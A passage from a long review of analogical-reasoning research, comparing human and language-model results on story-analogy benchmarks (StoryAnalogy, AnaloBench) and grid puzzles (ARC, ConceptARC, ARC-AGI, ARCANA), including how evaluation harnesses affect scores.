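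The analogy is also imperfect. The army corresponds to the rays, but the mines threaten the army itself, while the rays threaten the surrounding tissue. Students given a hint could still use the analogy. They did less well, with only 49 per cent finding the converging-rays solution, when the story had a similar setting and the same solution but gave the general a different problem.

The radiation problem is too famous to test whether a language model can notice an analogue, since the model has probably read it alongside the fortress story many times. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 rated the radiation story easier to understand and more plausible than a story about dolphins. The researchers suspect this was partly because of its training text.

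### What brings a story to mind

Gentner's hawk stories come from *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), a study of what people notice. In the study, 36 students read 32 stories. A week later, they read 20 new stories and wrote down any earlier one that came to mind. Other people rated each pair of stories from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other.

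| New story | Version for Karla the hawk | Recalled the earlier story | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar characters, same plot | An eagle gives feathers after a failed attack | 56% | 4.41 |
| Similar characters, different plot | An eagle gives feathers and then dies by them | 53% | 2.70 |
| Different characters, same plot | Zerdia sells computers after a failed attack | 12% | 4.16 |
| Different characters, different plot | Zerdia sells computers that later guide the missiles | 9% | 2.58 |

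People rated comparisons as sound when the plots matched, but the students were mostly reminded of stories with similar characters. Across all the pairs, the correlation between soundness ratings and reminders was almost zero (0.008), so the students' memories did not favour the comparisons people judged to be sound. The 12 per cent for far analogies is a low estimate, since an earlier run with 30 students got 44 per cent, but stories with similar characters were still recalled much more often in that run, at 78 per cent.

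A further experiment tested whether the students had simply forgotten the plots after a week. People were asked to choose between possible matches, and they could tell them apart by plot. They had kept the structure in memory, but a new story with the same structure did not bring it to mind.

Gentner and her co-authors modelled this with a program called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". It first searches memory quickly for anything that resembles the new situation, then compares the structure of the few candidates it finds. A far analogue can fail at the first stage even if its structure would have matched well at the second. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) still described most remindings as driven largely by surface similarities such as characters and settings.

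### StoryAnalogy: rating entities and relations separately

*StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same split between characters and plot to a much larger collection for testing language models. It contains 24,388 pairs of stories, and crowdworkers rated each pair twice from 0 to 3, once for how similar the things and topics are and once for how similar the relations are. The stories average about 20 tokens, usually in two sentences. A GPT-3.5 model wrote them using 28 example analogies written by the researchers, along with source material that included descriptions of scientific processes and everyday anecdotes.

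The researchers then combined the two ratings into one analogy score:

analogy score = relation similarity / (1 + entity similarity)

A pair scores highly if its relations match and its contents do not. The highest possible score is 3. These five pairs come from the collection, with scores worked out from the formula:

| First story | Second story | Entities | Relations | Analogy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
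| A stream becomes a river and flows on | A child becomes an adult and keeps maturing | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.75 |
| Tom discovers he has the wrong key | Jane discovers she has the wrong password | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| A building is only as strong as its foundation | A theory is only as dependable as its premises | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.13 |
| A man's memory is in fragments | A man's memories are a confused mess | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
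| A student reads a book and gains knowledge | A cat chases a mouse and hones its hunting | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.78 |

The fourth pair is nearly a paraphrase and the fifth is a weak comparison between unlike things, yet their scores are almost the same. Cheng and colleagues define the score as a plain ratio and add the 1 for numerical stability, since a pair with no shared entities would otherwise cause division by zero. Adding the 1 also changes the ranking. Without it, the student and the cat (1.75) would rank above the two memories (1.11), and the building and the theory (3.0) above the key and the password (2.7).

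Unlike Gentner's theory, the score rewards a pair for having dissimilar objects, so it measures both how distant the analogy is and how well the relations match.

In the first test, four language models rated the pairs, and Cheng and colleagues compared the results with the crowdworkers' analogy scores. The correlation was about 0.63 for people and between 0.01 and 0.05 for the models. Part of the difficulty may be that the score is a ratio of the entity and relation ratings, so an error in either one distorts it. The models did somewhat better on the separate ratings, where ChatGPT's correlations were 0.27 for entities and 0.19 for relations.

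The second test is multiple choice. Each question uses a pair that the crowdworkers rated above 2 for relations and below 1 for entities. The solver sees one story of the pair and four candidates: the other story, two random stories, and a look-alike chosen for its similar nouns. In the given story of one question, acid in rainwater breaks down rock, and plants grow in the rock. In the right answer, salty ocean water erodes metal, and corals thrive on the metal. In the look-alike, the roots of growing plants break up rock and their acids dissolve it.

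| | Right answer | Look-alike | Either random story |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7% | not reported | not reported |
| FlanT5-xxl | 45.4% | 37.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.1% | 55.8% | 7.1% |
| ChatGPT | 32.4% | 59.5% | 8.1% |
| LLaMa 65B | 28.6% | 59.7% | 11.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Three of the models scored not far above 25 per cent, but the models were not guessing. They easily rejected the random stories and then usually chose the look-alike, as GPT-4 did on the hardest ARN questions. Solved examples did not consistently help. GPT-3.5's score fell from 44.2 per cent with no examples to 33.1 per cent with three.

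GPT-3.5 did much better at writing analogies than at choosing them. When Cheng and colleagues asked it to write an analogous story for each of 40 stories, raters accepted about 76 per cent of the results as analogies. Much of the difference may arise because a model writing its own story doesn't have to rule out a wrong option that looks similar to the original.

### AnaloBench: from one sentence to thirty

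*AnaloBench* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests the two things that StoryAnalogy leaves out, long stories and search. The researchers first hired crowdworkers to write analogies, but the quality was poor, so four of the researchers wrote them instead. Each writer received a sentence, often one containing an idiom, and three random words, and wrote an analogous sentence that used the three words and avoided the original's topic. For example, "A fallen tree cannot provide shade" goes with "You can't pour from an empty cup."

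The set has 340 one-sentence stories in 47 groups of analogous stories. GPT-4 expanded each story into versions of about 10 and 30 sentences. For example, it turned "All that glitters is not gold" into a tale about a merchant who sells polished brass to a small town as royal treasure. The 1-, 10- and 30-sentence versions average 21, 226 and 553 tokens.

In the first task, the solver chooses the best analogue from four stories of the same length. The wrong answers come at random from other groups, so none are deliberately chosen to look similar. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

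| | 1 sentence | About 10 | About 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3% | 46.4% | 30.8% |
| Claude 2 | 68.2% | 30.2% | 25.9% |
| Tulu 2, 70 billion parameters | 71.8% | 51.2% | 31.5% |
| Tulu 2, 7 billion | 50.0% | 25.0% | 27.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 55.6% | 39.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 35.6% | 26.5% | 26.3% |

Ye and colleagues concluded that larger models do better on one-sentence stories but hardly any better on longer ones. Their figures clearly support the claim about longer stories only at thirty sentences. Increasing Llama 2 from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised its score by about 20 points on one-sentence stories, 13 on ten-sentence stories and 3 on thirty-sentence stories. The same increase raised the score of Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 with further training, by 22, 26 and 4 points, so size helped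 it most on ten-sentence stories.

On thirty-sentence stories, every model in the table except GPT-4 scored within seven points of guessing. Larger models may well have understood the stories better, but not well enough to choose correctly. If so, 70 billion parameters were too few for these models, and the flat scores don't mean that size stops helping. GPT-4 did much better, but OpenAI has not published its size, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from scale.

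The comparison between GPT-4 and people on thirty-sentence stories is weak. People scored 73.3 per cent and GPT-4 scored 60.7 per cent, but the human score comes from three readers who discussed their disagreements and settled on one answer to each of 30 questions. With so few questions, the human score could easily be off by eight points or more. The published figures for GPT-4 are also inconsistent. The introduction to *AnaloBench* gives the gap as 28.8 points, not 12.6. A separate check on only the questions that people got right, about 22 at this length, gives GPT-4 a score of 22.7 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with 60.7 per cent overall.

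GPT-4 had written the longer stories, but this gave it little advantage in reading them. When Ye and colleagues had Claude 2 write another set, GPT-4 scored 69.7 per cent on the ten-sentence stories and 57.6 per cent on the thirty-sentence ones, close to its scores on the stories it had written.

### Finding matches among 200 stories

The second task is closer to searching a memory. The model is given one story and a numbered bank of 200, and lists the ten most analogous. The bank is about 4,000 tokens long with one-sentence stories and about 110,000 with thirty-sentence stories. Among the models in the study, only GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 could process an input that long. The figures below show how many of a model's first three choices were right, on average.

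| | 1 sentence | About 10 | About 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42.9% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| Claude 2 | 10.2% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Always listing stories 1 to 10 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo could find analogues among 200 single sentences, but with longer stories it did no better than always answering with the numbers from 1 to 10. On the hard versions, both models often gave exactly that answer, because the prompt had used it to show the answer format. They seem to have stopped searching and copied the example. The prompt also told them to write only numbers, so they could not reason through the candidates in writing.

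Ye and colleagues did not test people on this task, because having them read 200 long stories for each question would have cost too much. It is therefore unknown how far below people the models scored.

### What the extra length tests

AnaloBench's longer stories do not contain deeper analogies, though they could if the extra sentences added relations that also had to match. GPT-4 expanded each sentence into a story without seeing the other sentence in the pair, so most of the added events have no counterpart in the other story. The stories expanded from "A fallen tree cannot provide shade" rest on one idea at every length, that something worn out or destroyed can no longer give. In Gentner's terms, the analogy is far but not very deep.

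Three other things change with length.

- **Reading.** The prompt for a four-way choice grows from roughly 100 tokens to 2,800.
- **Search.** With 200 candidates, the model has to compare one story with all the others and keep track of the best matches.
- **Extracting the structure.** The solver has to work out which few events of a long story carry its point.

An extra experiment with the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2 helps to separate the difficulty of search from other difficulties. Ye and colleagues fixed the total length of the candidates at 1,500 tokens, enough for 72 one-sentence stories, 6 ten-sentence stories or 3 thirty-sentence stories. Tulu got 5, 29 and 38 per cent right respectively, when guessing would have given about 1, 17 and 33. It had scored 71.8 per cent with four one-sentence candidates, so adding candidates was enough to make it fail on equally simple analogies.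 It also did little better than guessing with three long stories, which required hardly any searching. Ye and colleagues call the comparison between story length and total length inconclusive.

People's scores suggest that the structure of a long story is hard to extract. Thirty sentences are easy to read, but readers' accuracy fell from 96 to about 73 per cent once the stories reached ten sentences. It then stayed at that level as the stories grew to thirty sentences, while most models kept getting worse. Readers said the thirty-sentence stories were easier than the ten-sentence ones because the extra detail made them clearer.

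Some of the drop may come from the stories themselves. Ye and colleagues had Claude 3 check the longer versions, and it judged that the original sentence still followed from the story in at least 95 per cent of cases. But a sentence can follow from a story without being its main point. The tale of the brass merchant is also about greed and listening to the old, and a reader might reasonably match it with another story on either theme.

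Every question in both benchmarks also comes with a hint like Gick and Holyoak's, that there is an analogy to find. Their students could use the hint by trying each of three stories in turn. Gick and Holyoak thought this would be impractical in everyday life, where almost anything in memory might be relevant. With a bank of 200, trying each one takes more work but is still possible.

What a model learned in training is more like a person's long-term memory than its prompt is. Ye and colleagues did not test recall from training because they could not know which stories a model had seen. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) links such recall to tasks in which a model writes an analogy, since the model must draw on what it already knows. McGovern and colleagues describe a related technique, analogical prompting, in which a model comes up with a relevant example before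 solving the new problem. This worked better than giving the model solved examples, particularly with larger models such as GPT-4. But here too, the model is prompted to look for an analogue.

### Scores for newer models

The published results for both benchmarks cover only models from 2023 or earlier, which are now several generations old. No study appears to have tested the leading models of 2025 or 2026 on AnaloBench. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, found no systematic assessment of systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor tasks.

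*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) used StoryAnalogy's questions to study how newer models represent analogies internally. When a model answered correctly, its internal representations of the words in the two stories tended to align more strongly, even though the stories had few words in common. Such studies need access to a model's internal numbers, which companies do not publish for their strongest models.

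In the closest recent test of search, by McGovern and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well at ranking 20 short ARN stories. The models had to score every story, which makes it harder to skip the search, as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 seem to have done. Current models would therefore probably do much better than GPT-4 Turbo on AnaloBench's bank of single sentences. The result is weaker evidence about how they would handle 200 stories of thirty sentences each, because that prompt is many times longer.

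## Grid puzzles in ARC and ConceptARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Part of the problem is working out what the items in a grid are, whereas letter strings and number matrices have items that are already separate.

Each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce the second. This is the four-term format again, except that the solver sees several examples of "A is to B" before completing "C is to ____". Grids range from a single square to 30 by 30, and each square has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if every square is right.

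Many rules fit a single letter-string example, such as abc changing to abd. Grid puzzles reduce this ambiguity by giving extra examples, and a second and third rule out most of the possible rules, though often not all.

### A small task

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple task in which each input is a short row of squares and the output is the colour of the middle square. The version below is invented but has the same rule. People see the colours, while most studies give language models a number from 0 to 9 for each colour.

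| | What a person sees | What a model reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | blue, green, orange | 1 3 7 | green (3) |
| Second example | red, red, grey, light blue, light blue | 2 2 5 8 8 | grey (5) |
| Question | brown, red, pink | 9 2 6 | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "always green", "the second square" or "the middle square". The second example rules out the first two, since its output is not green and does not match its second square, which is red. The middle square of the question is red, so the answer is red. In Gentner's terms, the solver discards the colours, which are attributes, and keeps the relation of being in the middle of the row.

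Claude Sonnet 4 gave another rule for the original task that also fits both examples. It finds the numbers that appear least often, sorts them, and takes the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In the first example, all three numbers appear once and the second smallest is 3. In the second, only 5 appears once. The rule happened to give the right answer on the original question, but on the invented question it gives 6, or pink. Someone looking at colours would be unlikely to think of this rule, because colours can't be sorted from smallest to largest.

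### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problem, as distinct from stored knowledge. The puzzles therefore assume only a basic grasp of objects, counting and geometry, which Chollet considered close to innate in people. Chollet argued that a test with so few assumptions would allow a fair comparison between people and machines.

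The test seemed likely to resist memorising because each task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one does not solve another, and because a solver has only a few examples to learn from. Chollet also published only 800 of the original 1,000 tasks and kept the rest for testing. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) add in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that the knowledge the puzzles require is hard to specify, because even deciding which squares form an object can depend on the rest of the grid.

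Some people find the puzzles hard. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online post, cites a study of 1,729 crowdworkers who averaged 76 per cent on the training tasks and 64 per cent on the harder public evaluation tasks. About ten people tried each evaluation task, and at least one of them solved it in 99 per cent of cases.

### ConceptARC varies one concept at a time

A correct answer to a single ARC task is weak evidence that the solver understood the idea behind it. Moskvichev and Odouard built ConceptARC with Mitchell, a co-creator of Copycat, to provide better evidence. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different", and made ten tasks for each. Each task has three test grids, which gives 30 questions per concept and 480 in total.

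The tasks for one concept differ in shapes, sizes, colours and layouts. A solver that relies on an incidental feature of one task, such as the top object being red, should fail on the others. Success on all 30 questions therefore suggests it has grasped the concept. The designers also made the tasks easier than ARC's, which they thought might be too hard to be useful for research.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 did far worse than people on grid puzzles. The version of GPT-4 that read the puzzles as images did substantially worse than the one that read them as text.

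### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

By 2025, reasoning models had closed most of that gap. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave ConceptARC to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to produce the output grid and state the rule in plain words. They compared the results with unpublished grids and rule descriptions from the people tested in the original ConceptARC study.

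The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else. An incorrect rule does not fit the examples. One task, for instance, shows several shapes and removes the top one and the bottom one. The three models described it differently:

- **Claude** removed the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, which is the intended rule.
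- **Gemini** sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This fits the examples, but it is unintended, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.
- **o3** removed all the smallest shapes, which does not fit the examples.

Judging rules this way takes some interpretation. When four of the researchers separately sorted the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on about 85 per cent on average. The researchers also found that the models' grids followed from their stated rules in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined. The stated rules are therefore a reasonable guide to how the models reached their answers, though not a direct record.

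The table covers the text version, in which the models could write and run Python code. The last four rows break down each solver's correct answers.

| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 73% | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| …with the intended rule | 74.0% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| …with an unintended rule | 3.2% | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% |
| …with an incorrect rule | 4.1% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
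| …with a missing or unclear rule | 18.8% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

o3 slightly outscored people, but about 27 per cent of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The human figure is probably a little low, because almost a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to sort. Leaving those out raises it to 9 per cent.

A stricter score would count only right answers that come with the intended rule. By this score, o3 gets 55 per cent of all the questions, Gemini and Claude both get 44 per cent, and people get between 54 and 68 per cent, depending on how many of their unclear rules were the intended ones. So o3 no longer leads people, although it may still match them.

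With 52 per cent of its wrong grids, o3 also gave an unintended rule, which fitted every example but missed the designers' concept. Similarly, nearly half of GPT-4's errors on letter strings followed a valid rule, but not the one a person would choose.

People's rules also mentioned objects, shapes and lines more often, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows, columns and values. The researchers picked these two word lists after reading the rules, and they treat the comparison as preliminary.

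ConceptARC groups its tasks by concept, but this did not prevent shortcuts. On "horizontal and vertical", o3 scored 70 per cent and people 68, yet 45 per cent of the three models' valid rules for that concept were unintended. Grouping makes it harder to succeed by reusing one shortcut across tasks, but a model sees each task separately, with its own examples, and can find a new shortcut every time.

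#### Numbers and images

People saw coloured pictures, whereas the models read grids of numbers, which allow shortcuts that pictures do not. People given the numbers might use some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues acknowledge the point but reply that earlier claims about humanlike abstraction in models were based on scores from this number format.

When the models received images, their scores collapsed, even with Python:

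| | Text, right answers | Images, right answers | Images, intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Without Python, o3 got only 5.6 per cent of the image questions right. With Python, it often used computer-vision software to help read the picture. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, four times as often in Gemini's case. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so some of their failures came after they had understood the puzzle.

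Having to draw the answer may also affect the text scores. On counting tasks, which need only a small output, o3 got 80 per cent right, against 61 per cent for people. On "clean up" tasks, which involve removing stray marks and copying out the rest of the grid, o3 got 47 per cent right, against 89 per cent for people. Copying probably doesn't fully explain o3's lower score on these tasks, because more than half of the models' valid rules for "clean up" were unintended.

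The study also used only one attempt per question for its main results. When the researchers ran 48 questions three times, each model's overall scores were stable, but its rule fell into the same group all three times on only about 55 per cent of questions. All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

In a simpler check on a newer model, Beger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles and the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with symbols such as ! and & in place of the numbers. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the original puzzles and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual numbers. That is plausible, but the model might also process long grids of punctuation less accurately even without that training. Either way, it kept most of its accuracy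 on the original puzzles.

### Scores from 2024 to December 2026

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, runs yearly competitions on the puzzles and also tests commercial models on them. Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware, which excludes the leading commercial models.

| When | Test | Solver | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
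| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, competition | Best entry | about 54% |
| End of 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of o3, low and high effort | 76%, 88% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, competition | Best entry | 24.03% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, competition | Best entry | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
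| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, with provider adapter | 100% |

The o3 result was the first to pass the 2024 competition's target of 85 per cent, although o3 was not eligible to compete. The model was tested on 100 semi-private tasks, while the crowdworkers scored 64 per cent on the public ones, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts, out of the nine or ten who usually tried each one. A team from the chip company NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with a fine-tuned model of 4 billion parameters. ARC Prize put the entry's cost at $0.20 per task.

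*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 per cent on the private tasks, and three other teams also passed 85 per cent. Some of the gain since 2025 probably comes from better open models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. It used a model of 176 billion parameters, far larger than the 2025 winner's, compressed to fit on four graphics processors.

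In ARC Prize's own list of results, GPT-6.2 scores 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Smaller models are further behind on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test. Qwen3.8-27B, which did very badly at fixing letter sequences, scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of small video games with no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain the format in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. At each step the player receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a list of allowed actions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player uses on each level with the number people needed on their first try, and 100 per cent means matching people on every level of every game. The games are only loosely a test of analogy because they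 have no worked examples to map from, but a player can still apply what it learns on one level to the next.

### The software around the model

A language model needs a surrounding program, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends the model each grid, passes its chosen action to the game and decides how much of the history it sees. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness has affected scores as much as changing the model.

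| Model | Games | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3%, with OpenAI's settings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 95.35%, with Schema |
| GPT-6 Astra | Partly private | 62.7% | 99.9%, with provider adapter |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 49.8% | 97.5%, with provider adapter |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | 70.3% | 100%, with provider adapter |

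After GPT-5.6 Sol's poor official result, OpenAI first changed how the model's memory was handled, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some short notes but not the plan behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages. The score nearly tripled, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

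The provider adapter works in a similar way. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, while the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Remembering more evidently helped the model more than thinking longer before each move.

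Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, preserves memory and makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. The 95.35 per cent score is generous, because the researchers used a higher-effort setting to rerun any game on which the model scored below 80, and kept the better result. They also tested only on the public games, which developers can study in advance. Still, the same underlying model had previously scored 13.3 per cent.

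In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not a harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. This is a sensible rule for comparing models, but the standard harness can understate a model's capacity for abstraction, because a model that finds a rule and then forgets it can look worse at finding rules than it is.

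### Concepts, or search and practice

One explanation for the high scores is that models now form the concepts. The private ARC-AGI-2 tasks each have their own rule, so a model could not solve nine in ten of them by remembering answers. In ARC-AGI-3, random trial and error would waste moves and lower the score, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the games into logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. Even the three 2025 models in the ConceptARC study found the intended rule for 95 per cent of the questions when all their text attempts are pooled.

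The other explanation is that a solver can get the answers through search and practice on similar puzzles. ARC suits search unusually well, because a solver can check any proposed rule against the examples. Frieder's entry searches with agents that write a program for each task, test it and revise it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, called this kind of repeated refinement the defining theme of the 2025 competition.

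Search can solve some of the puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system that looks for short programs that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time for each. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch for an hour and a half only on ARC puzzles, without their hidden answers, and it solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation tasks. Vakde remarks that every concept those tasks need also appears in the training tasks. The same method scored only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal mentions another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, that reached 35.69 per cent on the 2026 public leaderboard.

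These small systems score far below 90 per cent, so simple search or practice does not account for the best scores, though the leading systems may be doing the same things on a much larger scale. A system that searches can still have concepts, as Copycat and the Structure-Mapping Engine both search. The important difference is which rule a solver chooses when several fit the examples, and checking against the examples cannot decide that. Gemini's rule about sorting shapes by size and colour number fit the examples as well as the intended rule did.

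High accuracy limits how often a model can rely on unintended rules. Such rules often fail on the test grid, as they did in half of o3's errors, so a model that gets 95 per cent right must usually choose rules that agree with the intended ones there. It could still have a different idea of why they work, as Claude did with the middle square. To find out, someone would have to repeat the study of stated rules, or the test with symbols, on models that score above 90 per cent, and nobody appears to have published either. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has long advocated building symbolic models of the world into AI, was pleased to see Astra construct them but considers it unknown how robust that ability is.

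Even the hardest static ARC tasks stay within one domain. The examples and the question both consist of coloured squares, so however complicated the rule is, the solver never has to see that two unlike things work the same way. Newer grid puzzles such as ARCANA base their rules on everyday objects and physical processes in an attempt to add distance between domains.

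## Grid puzzles based on everyday objects and physical processes

ARC's rules concern only coloured squares. A designer can make such puzzles test far analogy by taking the rule from something outside the grid. Sim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) automated this in *GIFARC*. They had one OpenAI model describe short animated images of things like snow piling up or water meeting an obstacle. Models then reduced each description to a few concepts and wrote a program that drew matching grids. This produced 10,000 puzzles, each labelled with its analogy and intended as training material.

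Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) used the same idea for a test in *ARCANA*. Their 200 puzzles represent things such as melting ice, rings dropping onto a column, a cat's outline and Kepler's second law of planetary motion. In the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 sets, they had found only two puzzles that represented something real as plainly, both about water. The new puzzles keep ARC's format and do not name what they represent, so the solver has to think of it unaided, like Gick and Holyoak's students who read the fortress story and got no hint.

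### From a process to a grid

The designers start from an everyday thing, which they call the "target", though in Gentner's terms it is the base and the grid is the target. They keep only the few concepts that govern how the thing changes. For the rings, these are movement, three dimensions, and one object hiding part of another. The same concepts can suggest another base, such as candles burning down in front of a cake.

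The designers sometimes add a concept to make the puzzle harder. In one puzzle, green squares stand for electric charge that flows along wires from one container to another. Each wire carries one square per time step, and only if the second container has room, so the solver has to follow the process step by step.

In the melting puzzle, ice melts only where it touches hot water. The melted ice and the hot water become cold water, which fills the same total number of squares and has a level surface. This rule leaves out much of the real physics, including the different densities of ice and water. The grids below are invented examples that follow the rule. I is ice (teal in the original), H is hot water (red), C is cold water (blue) and a dot is an empty square.

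| Example 1, before | After | Example 2, before | After | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| . . . . | . . . . | . . . . | . . . . | . I . | . . . |
| . . . . | . . . . | . . . . | . . . . | . I . | . . . |
| . I I . | . . . . | . I I . | . I I . | . I . | C C C |
| . I I . | C C C C | . I I . | . I I . | H H H | C C C |
| H H H H | C C C C | C C C C | C C C C | H H H | C C C |

In the first example, four squares of ice and four of hot water become eight of cold water. In the second, the ice sits on cold water and nothing happens, so the hot water must cause the melting. The question has three squares of ice and six of hot water, so the answer is nine squares of cold water, which fill three rows of a container three squares wide. The rule that hot water makes the top row of ice vanish and everything below it turn blue would also match both examples, but it would fill four rows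 in the question.

Two related puzzles change what makes the ice melt. In one, it melts only if sunlight falls on it, and in the other, it melts only if no light-blocking glass is above it. A solver who recognises melting ice still has to work out the cause from the examples.

The most abstract puzzle is based on Kepler's second law, under which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. In the puzzle, an outline stands for the orbit, a red square for the sun, and green lines for the planet's position at the start and end of a period. Purple squares fill the area between the lines, and the input and output have the same number of them. Ellipses and slanted lines are hard to draw with squares, and Chen and colleagues admit that the puzzle is a little far-fetched. One of the six people who tried it solved it.

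### What people scored

Chen and colleagues recruited undergraduates through a university platform and kept the 80 who passed an attention check. At least six students answered each puzzle, giving 1,659 answers in total. The students had one attempt per question, up to 120 hours to finish, tools for copying and rotating shapes, and a bonus for each correct grid. They also wrote what each puzzle reminded them of.

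Under strict marking, where every square must be right, 58.35 per cent of the answers were correct. Another 10.61 per cent contained only a slip, such as a fish's tail one square out of place, which raises the figure to 68.96 per cent. At least two people solved 93.5 per cent of the puzzles under strict marking. This two-person standard, also used by ARC-AGI-2, is easy to meet with about eight answers per puzzle. Nearly all the puzzles are therefore solvable, although a typical student got about four in ten wrong.

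People who gave a good analogy were much more likely to get the grid right. Chen and colleagues measure the link with φ, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. Leaving out the slips, they found φ = 0.391 and called the association moderate. Their published totals and odds ratio (25.6) imply roughly these counts:

| | Accepted analogy | No accepted analogy |
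|---|---|---|
| Right grid | 955 | 13 |
| Wrong grid | 382 | 133 |

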